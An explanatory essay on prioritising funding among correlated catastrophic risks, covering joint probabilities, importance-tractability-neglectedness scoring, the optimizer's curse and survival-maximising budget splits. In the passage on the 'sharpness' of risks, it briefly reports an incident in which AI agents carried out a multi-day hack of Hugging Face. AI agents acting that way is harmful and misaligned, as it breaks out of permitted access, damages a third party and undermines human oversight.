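# Which catastrophic risks to fund research on first when the risks are linked

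## Limited research money and catastrophes that may be linked

Several kinds of disaster could kill a large part of humanity or end the species, and a fairly small group of foundations, governments and universities pays for research on preventing them. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord sorted the dangers into natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons, biological risks, environmental risks, artificial intelligence (AI) whose aims conflict with human ones, and risks that nobody has identified yet. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises his list and traces the academic study of these risks to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

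An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophic risk is any risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Effective Thesis' *Prioritising existential and catastrophic risk reduction*, a guide to research topics for students, gives hundreds of millions of deaths as an example of the scale. A war that killed 500 million people would therefore be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt civilisation.

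Money for research on catastrophic risks is scarce. In a lecture on extinction risk, a minister at the Australian Treasury (2026) gave two economic reasons why markets and governments probably spend too little on reducing it. Much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot pay for it now, and safety from extinction is a global public good, so countries benefit even if they contribute nothing. A foundation that wants to help has a fixed budget to divide among several possible catastrophes, so a grant for pandemic research leaves less for research on nuclear risks. The research may also take five or ten years to yield anything usable.

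### Ranking, allocation and sequencing

People who discuss this problem often confuse three questions: which risk matters most (ranking), how to split the budget (allocation), and what to fund first (sequencing). The answers can favor different risks. A foundation could consistently judge that AI is the greatest danger, that the foundation's next $10 million would achieve most in pandemic research, where good experiments lack funding, and that an asteroid survey has to start this year because the only suitable telescope is about to close.

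The top-ranked risk should not necessarily get the whole budget, for two reasons. First, risks differ in addressability, which is how much a given sum of money raises the chance of surviving them, and money may have almost no effect on a very large risk. Second, returns fall as a funder uses up the best projects. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025), which presents a model for homeland-security planners with a fixed budget and many hazards, gives an example of a steep fall. The first $1 million reduces the model's measure of total risk from $7.6 billion to $5.0 billion, while a second million reduces it only to $4.6 billion.

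The order in which to fund research also depends on when each risk arrives. Some risks accumulate year by year and others come all at once at a transition, so a smaller risk that arrives early may need research now. Much of the literature on timing concerns total risk rather than which risk to work on. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, a mathematical model posted on a discussion forum, calculates how fast a philanthropist should spend over an unlimited future. Its author acknowledges that spending in the model lowers the chance of extinction only at the moment it occurs, and that this and other simplifications probably bias the result towards giving too late. This simplification matters a great deal for research, which has to be funded years before it provides any protection and may then protect people for decades.

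### Two risks in one table

The harm from ordinary disasters adds up, so a town that suffers a flood and then a fire is worse off than one that suffers only the flood. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) point out in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that extinction is different, because once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others happen too. The funder's main concern is therefore the chance that at least one of them happens, which can't be calculated from their separate probabilities alone.

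Suppose humanity faces two risks over the coming century. Risk A is an engineered pandemic that ends humanity, with a probability of 20%. Risk B is a nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot from burning cities) severe enough to do the same, with a probability of 10%. These figures are invented, and deliberately high to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | B would strike | B would not strike | Total |
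|---|---|---|---|
| A would strike | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| A would not strike | 8% | 72% | 80% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The totals at the edges, 20% for A and 10% for B, are the marginal probabilities. Each is the probability of one catastrophe, whether or not the other happens. The 2% in the top left is the joint probability, which is the probability that both would strike if neither prevented the other. Humanity survives only in the 72% at the bottom right.

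This table assumes that the two risks are independent, meaning that the probability of both striking is the product of their separate probabilities, here 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Learning that A would strike would not change the estimate for B, which is 10% whether A strikes (2 of 20 percentage points) or not (8 of 80). The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%, slightly less than the 30% from adding the two probabilities.

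Insurers use the same formula. *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) applies it to the chance that at least one of several lines of business runs out of reserves, but cautions that independence is a convenient benchmark which "excludes common shocks". Without independence, an insurer also needs the joint probabilities inside the table, because the marginal probabilities at its edges don't determine them. With marginal probabilities of 20% and 10%, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 10%. If it is above 2%, the two risks are positively dependent, meaning that each is more likely in worlds where the other would strike, and if it is below 2%, they are negatively dependent.

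### How both can strike when the first ends everything

A reader may object that the top-left cell must be empty, because if the pandemic kills everyone in 2050, nobody is left to start a nuclear war in 2070.

The cell describes what would happen if the other catastrophe did not occur. The same problem arises in medicine when a patient has two fatal diseases. The patient can die only once, but each disease would be fatal without the other, one in March and the other in June. A doctor who cures only the first extends the patient's life by three months. Likewise, a funder who prevents a pandemic in 2050 gains only twenty years if the world is heading for nuclear winter in 2070, although the grant was meant to secure a long future.

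One drawback of this way of speaking is that nobody can count past cases in which two extinctions would both have occurred, so any figure for the joint probability has to come from models, expert judgement or evidence on smaller disasters. The phrase "out of the way" is also somewhat vague. A programme that stopped the pandemic by putting laboratories under international inspection might also improve relations between the great powers, and so lower the risk of nuclear war. The joint probability leaves out such side effects, so they need separate treatment.

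### Four things called correlation

People who write about linked catastrophes use "correlation" to mean at least four different things, and a funder would respond to each differently.

One way risks can be linked is through a shared cause, a condition that raises several risks at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century. If there is a war, the probability of the pandemic (A), perhaps from a weapons programme, is 60% and that of the nuclear winter (B) is 40%. Without a war, the probabilities are 10% and 2.5%. Suppose also that the two risks are independent of each other if there is a war, and also if there is not. Averaging over war and peace gives 20% for A and 10% for B, the same marginal probabilities as in the table. But the joint probability is (0.20 × 0.60 × 0.40) + (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.025) = 5%, two and a half times the earlier figure of 2%. The inside of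 the table changes to 5% for both, 15% for A alone, 5% for B alone and 75% for neither.

The chance of survival has risen from 72% to 75%. Each catastrophe is as likely as before, but the two now happen together more often, so the chance of escaping both is higher. Ruling out the war would raise the chance of survival further, to 0.90 × 0.975, or about 88%.

A second kind of link is one catastrophe triggering another. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with the resources they have), defines a compound existential risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events. It borrows an illustration from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic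 to theirs, which became too congested for planes to taxi and take off on separate routes. In the entry's example at the scale of civilisation, climate change raises international tensions, which then set off a race to build AI. People have to survive the first event in such a chain for the second to threaten them. A funder could therefore work on preventing the first event or on stopping it from leading to the second.

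The third is a property of projects more than of the risks. Work on one risk can change another, even when the two are independent, and this effect is called a spillover. Some spillovers help and others do harm. In the homeland-security model, effective projects that reduce several hazards at once are often recommended across different budgets. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* raises the worry that preventing human extinction also lengthens the time in which humans could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, which would offset part of the benefit and might outweigh it.

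Finally, errors in the estimates can be correlated. Nobody knows how well the survivors of a collapse would recover, and the estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change all rely on a guess about this. If the guess is too hopeful, all three estimates are too low. Shared ignorance raises the joint probability just as a shared cause does. Suppose two risks are equally likely to be 30% each or 10% each, and are independent in either case. Each then has an overall probability of 20%, but the probability of both is the average of 9% and 1%, which is 5%, rather than the 4% given by multiplying 20% by 20%. A funder can try to make a shared cause such as war less likely, whereas shared ignorance calls for more research, which does not by itself make anybody safer.

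Dependence of this last sort can also be negative. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) considers a hostile artificial general intelligence and the "great filter", a hypothetical barrier that stops civilisations from spreading through space and would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. He assumes that humanity faces at most one of these perils, so the top-left cell of a table for the two would be zero. The usual reason for thinking they exclude each other is that an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space, and so would not explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Miller concludes that convincing evidence for both perils should possibly make people more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one, because if at most one can be real, strong evidence for both means that some of the evidence is misleading.

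### An unsolved research question

The Forethought Foundation's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risk* lists possible projects, including the general question of how best to spend money on "a portfolio of arbitrary correlated extinction risks". The philosopher William MacAskill founded the foundation, a research centre, in 2018. The EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* dates the list to 2021 and reports that the foundation shut down in 2024.

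The question assumes that averting a risk is worth less when it is correlated with other risks than when it is anti-correlated. The table supports this, since eliminating B saves only the worlds in which B would strike alone, which are 8% of worlds under independence, 5% with the great-power war as a shared cause, and 10% if A and B exclude each other. The foundation also asked researchers to consider what kind of world is saved. Stopping an asteroid saves an average world, while stopping a nuclear war saves a world whose civilisation was prone to nuclear war, and that world's future is presumably worth less.

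Effective Thesis later offered the question to students as an open topic. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) had already asked a closely related question, which was how to divide funds between preventing catastrophes, reducing their consequences and other social investments. They suggested a 2015 paper by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck as a starting point. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophy, economics and psychology, closed at the end of July 2025, and no title in its long list of publications addresses how to divide funds among correlated risks.

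Some newer work comes close to addressing linked extinction risks. Elga and colleagues work out how to split a fixed budget among several existential risks, but they assume that the risks are independent. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) drops that assumption and considers a planner who must distribute protection, such as vaccines or flood defences, without knowing how failures in different places depend on one another. The planner must trade equal protection against uncertainty about the total loss. But that total is the sum of the local losses, so dependence changes how widely it can vary without changing its average. With extinction, dependence changes the chance of survival itself, so the planner's answer does not carry over directly.

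In place of a general solution there are eight partial views about where the money should go first:

- Score each risk separately, by its size, its neglect and the ease of making progress on it, and fund the highest score.
- Maximise the chance of surviving every risk, which makes the value of work on one risk depend on the odds of surviving the rest.
- Correct each score for overlap, so that a risk earns less credit for worlds that another catastrophe would end anyway.
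- Choose the whole set of projects together, because a project costly enough to strain the budget changes what the others are worth.
- Start with the risk that has the nearest deadline, since research that arrives after the catastrophe is useless.
- Start with the risk whose solution would change all the others, for which advanced AI is the usual candidate; *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), for instance, asks whether an early or a late arrival of superintelligent AI would leave total existential risk lower.
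- Pay for work on shared causes and on general resilience, and leave the individual catastrophes for later.
- Measure the links between the risks before committing most of the money.

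## Scoring each risk separately and funding the highest score

Analysts usually score each catastrophic risk using facts about that risk alone, then recommend funding the one with the highest score. This is an index rule, a procedure that computes each option's score from that option alone and always picks the highest.

The main advantage of scoring each risk separately is that it takes few numbers. A funder comparing ten risks needs ten scores. Describing how the ten are linked would take 45 joint probabilities for the pairs alone, and a full table of every combination of catastrophes has 1,024 cells. Separate scores are also easy to check and update. If a better vaccine halves the danger from pandemics, the analyst changes one score. A critic who disagrees with the ranking can point to the figure that seems wrong.

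When risks are small and independent, scoring them separately loses very little accuracy. Two independent risks of 2% and 1% would both occur with a probability of 0.02%, so eliminating the smaller one lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.98 percentage points instead of 1. Links between risks can make the error larger. In the great-power war example, eliminating nuclear winter lowers the chance of catastrophe by only half of nuclear winter's marginal probability. But the gaps between problems may be far larger than this error. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that choosing the right problem can multiply a person's impact more than 100 times. If one risk scores 100 times higher than another, halving its score doesn't change the order.

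### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The most common scoring method multiplies three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good that one more dollar does. For existential risks, "solving 1% of the problem" can mean removing 1% of the probability of the catastrophe. Analysts usually treat the losses from different existential catastrophes as roughly equal and compare only probabilities.

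Here is an example with invented figures for a funder with $1 million to give.

| | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability this century | 2% | 5% |
| Importance: risk removed by solving 1% of the problem | 0.02 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Tractability: share of the problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Current world spending | $100 million | $500 million |
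| Neglectedness: rise in spending from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| Risk removed by an extra $1 million | 0.002 percentage points | 0.0004 percentage points |

The pandemic grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, five times as much as the nuclear grant does, although nuclear winter is the more likely disaster.

These scores apply only to the next dollar. To estimate progress as spending grows, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds the assumption, from a talk by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, that importance and tractability stay the same however much people have already spent. Progress then grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, about 7% in the pandemic example. The first 7% would cost an extra $100 million, the second $200 million and the third $400 million.

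In *tlevin's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, tlevin argues that people overuse neglectedness and should look directly at importance and tractability at current margins. The formula allows this because tractability times neglectedness is the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves. A funder who can estimate that share from actual project proposals doesn't need to estimate the two factors separately. Separating them helps mainly when a funder knows how much the world spends on a risk and little else about it.

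### Ord's use of the framework

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines the importance of an existential risk as the amount it contributes to total existential risk. Read strictly, this definition already allows for overlap, so nuclear winter in the earlier table of independent risks would count for 8 points instead of 10. Comparing marginal probabilities is a shortcut that turns Ord's definition into an index rule.

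Ord then proposes a principle of proportionality for dividing the whole world's spending. If several risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should ideally fund each one in proportion to its contribution to total risk. A single funder should move actual global spending towards that ideal.

Suppose three risks contribute 6, 3 and 1 percentage points, and the world has $1 billion a year to spend on them. Under the principle, they should get $600 million, $300 million and $100 million. If the world currently spends $300 million, $600 million and $100 million, a foundation with $20 million should spend all of it on the largest risk, which is $300 million short. The world as a whole should therefore spread its money across the risks, while a small funder should often focus on one.

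Ord also gives extra weight to risks that are soon, sudden or sharp. A soon risk could strike early, which leaves less time to prepare, while people facing a later risk will probably have more knowledge and money. A sudden risk unfolds too quickly for society to respond once the danger is visible, unlike climate change, which governments have had decades to react to. A sharp risk arrives without smaller disasters of the same kind to warn people. Pandemics are less sharp because they vary in size, and a moderate one can frighten governments into preparing for a worse one. All three features make it less likely that other people will solve the problem later, so they are reasons to fund work now.

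### Where the principle of proportionality comes from

Ord credits the principle to Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Around 2014 Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of essays on estimating the value of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that each problem has a spending threshold, and that reaching it solves the problem completely.

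In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt asks when a single funder should stop paying for such research. He assumes that if the funder has spent *z* so far, one more dollar has a chance *k*/*z* of producing the solution this year, where *k* is a constant. This fits the belief that the total needed for a solution is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 times current spending as between 10 and 100 times. If having the solution a year earlier is worth *B*, the extra dollar is worth *kB*/*z*. Holding the dollar for a year instead earns interest *i*. The funder should therefore spend until the two are equal, which happens when *z* = *kB*/*i*. With interest at 3% and *k* at 1/15, total spending should be about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

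The expression *kB*/*z* has the same form as the three-factor framework, with *B* as importance, *k* as tractability and 1/*z* as neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust.

The result also implies that if several problems have the same *k* and the funder takes each to its best level, total spending on each will be proportional to its yearly benefit. But the essay does not give a rule for dividing money among risks, and it assumes that a solution pays off every year, which is not true of a solution to a danger that humanity faces only once.

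Four critics who reviewed Ord's chapter on a forum traced the principle of proportional allocation to another article by Cotton-Barratt. He states it there as a conjecture, and most of the article concerns other rules for dividing money.

A short proof assumes logarithmic returns and the same tractability *T* for all risks. If the world spends *x* on risk *j*, which has probability *p*, an extra dollar removes *pT*/*x* of risk. At the best split, this amount is equal for all risks, because otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would make the world safer. Since *T* is the same for all risks, *x* must be proportional to *p*.

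The best split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress grew with the square root of spending, the best split would be proportional to the squares of the probabilities, and the three risks of 6, 3 and 1 points would get about 78%, 20% and 2% of the money, instead of the 60%, 30% and 10% they get under logarithmic returns. If returns did not diminish at all, the largest risk would get everything. The proof also adds up the effects of the grants as if the risks never overlapped. It is still a conjecture that research on real catastrophes has logarithmic returns and that treating all risks as equally tractable is the right response to ignorance.

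### How funders and advisers rank risks now

80,000 Hours multiplies scale, neglectedness and solvability, which are its names for the same three factors. Its top three problems, which are nearly tied, are loss of control of advanced AI systems, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great-power conflict, climate change, global health and animal suffering rank lower. Neglectedness explains part of this order. 80,000 Hours puts climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, spending against the worst pandemics at probably under $10 billion, and spending on AI alignment and control (keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with what people intend) at about $1 billion. It estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, and that only tens work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power.

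The largest funder with published figures for both AI and pandemics is probably Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose name was Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has long used an informal version of the three-factor framework to choose causes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these commitments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
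| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

The two areas together made up at most about 42% of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025, since Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for all causes at over $1 billion. Funding grew faster than planned in 2026. In the spring, Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity during the year (*Request for Proposals Biosecurity*, 2026), and it has already passed that figure.

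In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed about $5.40 to AI for every dollar to biosecurity. Under the principle of proportionality, Ord's guesses of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would imply a global ratio of three to one. If the 80,000 Hours figures are roughly right, the world may spend much more on pandemics than on AI alignment, so a funder who followed the principle would lean heavily towards AI. Coefficient Giving did not necessarily apply it. It says it is moving faster because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, a wave of new philanthropic money may follow, and organisations need time to grow before they can use that money. It also says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact.

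The same figures show how quickly a neglectedness score can go out of date. If the world spent $1 billion a year on AI alignment and one funder added several hundred million, the score for the next dollar would fall by perhaps a quarter or a third, assuming nothing else changed.

Both organisations recognise links between risks. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could help a non-specialist build a bioweapon, and that Russia might attack the United States to avoid falling permanently behind in AI. Coefficient Giving (2026) cites AI's effect on biological weapons as a reason for its call for biosecurity proposals. But the three-factor product has no separate term for these links. An analyst can raise the importance of AI to cover AI-assisted pandemics, but anyone who then adds the AI and pandemic scores will count those pandemics twice. Coefficient Giving's account of its expansion reports the two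 areas separately and gives no method for adjusting one for the other.

The reasons for this are partly historical. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), Open Philanthropy's first look at the field, took no strong view on whether work on particular risks or work across risks would achieve more. It did say that Open Philanthropy understood somewhat better what philanthropy could do about individual risks.

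Ignoring the links between risks may do no harm when their scores are very different. It matters more at the top of the 80,000 Hours list, where three problems have nearly equal scores and two involve the same technology. Even a modest correction for overlap could change their order.

### Is tractability too important to leave out?

Ord's critics complain that he spends much of his book on how probable the risks are and hardly any on how tractable they are, although his framework gives both equal weight. They doubt that the risks are equally tractable. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation. Researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so the critics would give more weight to the possibility that the AI problem is very hard to solve.

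One reply comes from Cotton-Barratt's simplest formula for a field with other funders. The value of an extra dollar is *Bp* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)), where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending and *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. He applies it to nuclear fusion, assuming a yearly benefit of $1 trillion, yearly spending of $5 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown 100-fold. Each extra dollar then yields about $22. If success instead required 1,000-fold growth, each extra dollar would yield about $14. A tenfold mistake about difficulty therefore changes the result by only about a third, because difficulty enters the formula through a logarithm.

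The reply works only for problems that people can probably solve. The score is proportional to the chance of success, *p*, so a problem with a 5% chance of having any solution scores one-sixteenth as high as one with an 80% chance. Cotton-Barratt accepts this and gives building a perpetual motion machine as an example of a problem with tractability close to zero. Some researchers believe that nobody can make superintelligent AI safe with anything like current methods, so the objection matters for AI, the risk that most rankings put first.

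Assuming that all risks are equally tractable hides another problem, which is that a risk may be large because it is hard to reduce. When the difficulty is uncertain, scoring size and tractability separately can then overstate the value of funding. Suppose AI alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 2% and an extra 1% of spending solves 0.2% of the problem. If it is hard, the risk is 18% and the same spending solves 0.02%. An analyst who averages each factor first multiplies an average risk of 10 by an average tractability of 0.11 and gets 1.1. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 0.38, about a third as much. The first figure is too high because it partly combines the size of the hard problem with the tractability of the easy one.

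Leaving tractability aside, the critics also found no rule for combining the probabilities with soonness, suddenness and sharpness. They imagine one person who puts AI first because it is the likeliest catastrophe and a sharp one, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and could make other catastrophes more likely. The framework doesn't settle the dispute, and each person can choose weights that support a conclusion they already held. The facts behind a description like "sharp" can also change. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If incidents like this prompt governments and companies to act, AI is a less sharp risk than it seemed.

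A defender of the framework could reasonably reply that the extra factors should only break ties, but then the published scores wouldn't fully determine the order of funding.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates of existential risk are very uncertain. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. A calculation on an effective altruism forum puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Over a century, that is more than a million times lower than Ord's estimate. Ord also counts a collapse without recovery, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

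Ranking such estimates introduces a bias. Suppose the true probability is 0.25% for threat A and 1% for threat B. If an analyst estimates A at 2% and B at 1.1%, A ranks first because of an eightfold error. Overestimated risks tend to rank high, so the top estimate is probably too high even if analysts are no more likely to overestimate than to underestimate. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

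A blogger's simulation from June 2026 tries to measure the effect for existential risks. It has three steps:

- It draws true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law with a floor of 1 in 10 million. Threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common.
- It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, with errors in both directions equally likely.
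- It ranks the estimates, compares the top one with the truth, and repeats the whole process thousands of times.

In the median run, the top estimate is about 60,000 times too high. The threat with the highest estimate typically appears to have a probability of about 1%, when its true probability is about 1 in a million. The overestimate falls to about 1,000-fold with ten threats and rises to about a million-fold with 1,000. The size of the errors matters even more than the number of threats. If 68% of estimates fall within a factor of 10 of the truth, the overestimate shrinks by a factor of about 100.

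The simulation also suggests that ranking favours the least certain risks. In a second version, half the threats are "grounded", with typical errors of a factor of 10, and half are "speculative", with typical errors of a factor of 100. The true probabilities for both groups come from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but is actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is about 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. Someone who considered the AI figure much less certain could therefore accept both estimates as honest guesses and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater risk.

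There are good reasons not to take the factor of 60,000 literally, as the author acknowledges. The argument for using a power law is that earthquakes, floods, wars and many other hazards roughly follow one. But those power laws describe how events of one kind vary in size, while the simulation covers different kinds of threat. The chosen floor is also very low. Under these assumptions, a threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of truly exceeding 1%, so the chance that any of the 100 does is about 0.1%. The assumptions therefore almost rule out large existential risks before any estimates are considered.

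The simulation also treats errors as independent. If a shared mistake inflates every estimate equally, the ranking stays the same. The author found in earlier work that correlated errors weaken the curse and correlated true values strengthen it, and expects the curse to be weaker overall.

Extra scrutiny may not correct the highest estimates. More trials can correct an overestimate of a medical treatment's effect, but there are no trials of human extinction. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasts within teams converged very little, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Different groups keep putting AI, pandemics and nuclear war near the top, whereas the simulation usually produces a new winner each time. This consistency might suggest that real rankings contain more information than simulated ones, but it is weak evidence because many of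 the people who make the rankings know and influence one another, and so may share the same errors.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards a starting expectation, and to move less certain estimates further. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did something similar when it divided its estimate for deworming programmes by about eight because the estimate relied heavily on one trial.

Suppose an analyst expects a typical serious threat to have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of 10. New estimates put AI at 10% and nuclear war at 0.1%, with a typical error of a factor of 100 for AI and about a factor of 3 for nuclear war. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the analyst's updated median is 0.04% for AI and 0.06% for nuclear war, so nuclear war now ranks first.

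However, a funder who wants to maximise the chance of survival should use the average probability instead of the median, and the average gives more weight to the possibility that the AI risk is large. The averages are about 0.33% for AI and 0.11% for nuclear war, which puts AI first again. Its lead has shrunk from a factor of 100 to a factor of three, and differences in tractability, current spending or overlap with other risks could easily reverse that lead.

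## Maximising the chance of surviving every risk when risks are independent

A three-factor score measures how much a grant lowers one risk, but humanity survives only if it gets through all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. A grant that raises one of these chances by a few percentage points therefore raises the overall chance more when the other chances are high.

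In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. One project would raise the first chance to 9%, and another would raise the second to 80%. The first project is better, although the second removes eight times as many percentage points of risk. The first raises the chance of surviving both catastrophes from 1.6% to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while the second raises it to 3.2% (4% × 80%). Preventing the second catastrophe makes no difference in the 96% of cases where the first one ends humanity.

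### The best way to split a budget

In the general version of the problem, a funder has a budget *T* to divide among several independent risks. Humanity has a chance *s* of surviving a given risk without further spending. The risk's addressability, *a*, is the rise in that chance per unit of money, so spending *v* raises it to *s* + *av*. The funder chooses the amounts to maximise

(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × … × (*s*ₙ + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ)

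An extra dollar for risk 1 adds *a*₁ to the first bracket, so it adds *a*₁ times the product of the other brackets to the overall chance of survival, *S*. That product equals *S* divided by the first bracket, so the dollar raises *S* by *S* × *a*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁). Since the starting value of *S* is the same whichever risk gets the dollar, the dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability. Elga and colleagues call this ratio the risk's "complacency". Complacency is low if humanity is unlikely to survive the risk, if money does a lot to reduce the risk, or both.

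Spending *v* on a risk raises its ratio by exactly *v*, because (*s* + *av*) ÷ *a* = *s*/*a* + *v*. The funder should therefore start with the lowest ratio and fund that risk alone until its ratio equals the second lowest. From then on the two risks get equal amounts until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. All the risks that received money then have the same ratio, and no other risk has a lower one. If *k* risks receive money and *c̄* is the average of their starting ratios, risk *i* gets

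*v*ᵢ = *T*/*k* + (*c̄* − *s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ)

This is an equal share, plus or minus the difference between the risk's ratio and the average. *k* is the largest number for which all *k* risks get a positive amount.

Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving one risk and a 70% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 25 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to this gain start at 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 for the first risk and 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for the second. The first 40% of the budget goes to the first risk, which raises its ratio by 0.4 to 2.8. The two risks share the remaining 60% equally, so the first gets 70% of the budget and the second gets 30%.

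| Split (first risk / second risk) | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 60% | 70% | 42.0% |
| 70/30 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 60.1% |
| 50/50 | 72.5% | 82.5% | 59.8% |
| 100/0 | 85% | 70% | 59.5% |
| 0/100 | 60% | 95% | 57.0% |

A third risk with a 90% chance of survival and the same addressability would have a ratio of 3.6. The first two risks end with ratios of 3.1, so the third would get no funding until the budget had doubled.

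The two risks in the table would score equally on risk removed per dollar, since each dollar removes the same number of percentage points from either. A funder who broke the tie by choosing the second risk would end up three points below the best result. Splitting the money evenly would leave the funder only a quarter of a point below it, even though both risks are enormous.

The ratio *s*/*a* depends only on facts about one risk. If the risks are independent, a funder deciding where the next dollar should go can therefore keep using separate scores, provided each score is divided by the chance of surviving that risk. In the earlier comparison of grants, the pandemic grant removed five times as much risk as the nuclear grant. The chance of survival was 98% for the pandemic risk and 95% for the nuclear risk, so the correction reduces this factor from 5 to about 4.8. Separate scores are not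 enough to divide a large budget, because the amount one risk should get depends on the ratios of the others.

### What the formula assumes

The formula needs three assumptions, the first of which is that returns are linear, so the last million dollars spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by as many percentage points as the first million. Elga and colleagues accept that this is usually unrealistic and say that more complicated mathematics can handle diminishing returns. The rule for the next dollar stays the same, but *a* falls as spending grows.

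The second assumption is that the budget can't eliminate any single risk. If humanity had a 95% chance of surviving a risk and the whole budget could add 25 percentage points, a fifth of the budget would remove the risk completely. The formula might still assign that risk more than a fifth, which would push the chance of survival above 100%.

The third assumption is that the risks are independent. If they are correlated, the chance of surviving them all is no longer the product of the chances of surviving each one. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks, according to the notes in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*.

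### Experiments on how people split the money

Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, and his two co-authors also tested whether people's intuitions about how to split a budget come close to the best split. They recruited Americans online in November 2023 and January 2024, and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who finished and passed a check question. Each participant played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. In the first experiment, participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. The researchers generated 120 of these problems at random and gave each person six.

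The 783 participants in the first experiment spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, about the same as a 65/27/8 split, and the participants' had 1.03, about the same as a 50/30/20 split. Part of this gap may come from averaging, because the researchers seem to have calculated entropy from the average answer to each problem. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between the two that nobody chose.

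Participants also gave too little weight to humanity's chance of surviving each disaster. This is hard to see in a plot of their spending against that chance, because in the random problems the chance of survival and the addressability always added up to less than 100%. Money could therefore do little about the disasters that humanity would probably survive. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a simple model in which a risk gets less money the higher its survival chance and more money the higher its addressability, with a separate weight for each.

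| | Weight on survival chance | Weight on addressability |
|---|---|---|
| Best allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| Participants, first experiment | 0.97 | 2.39 |
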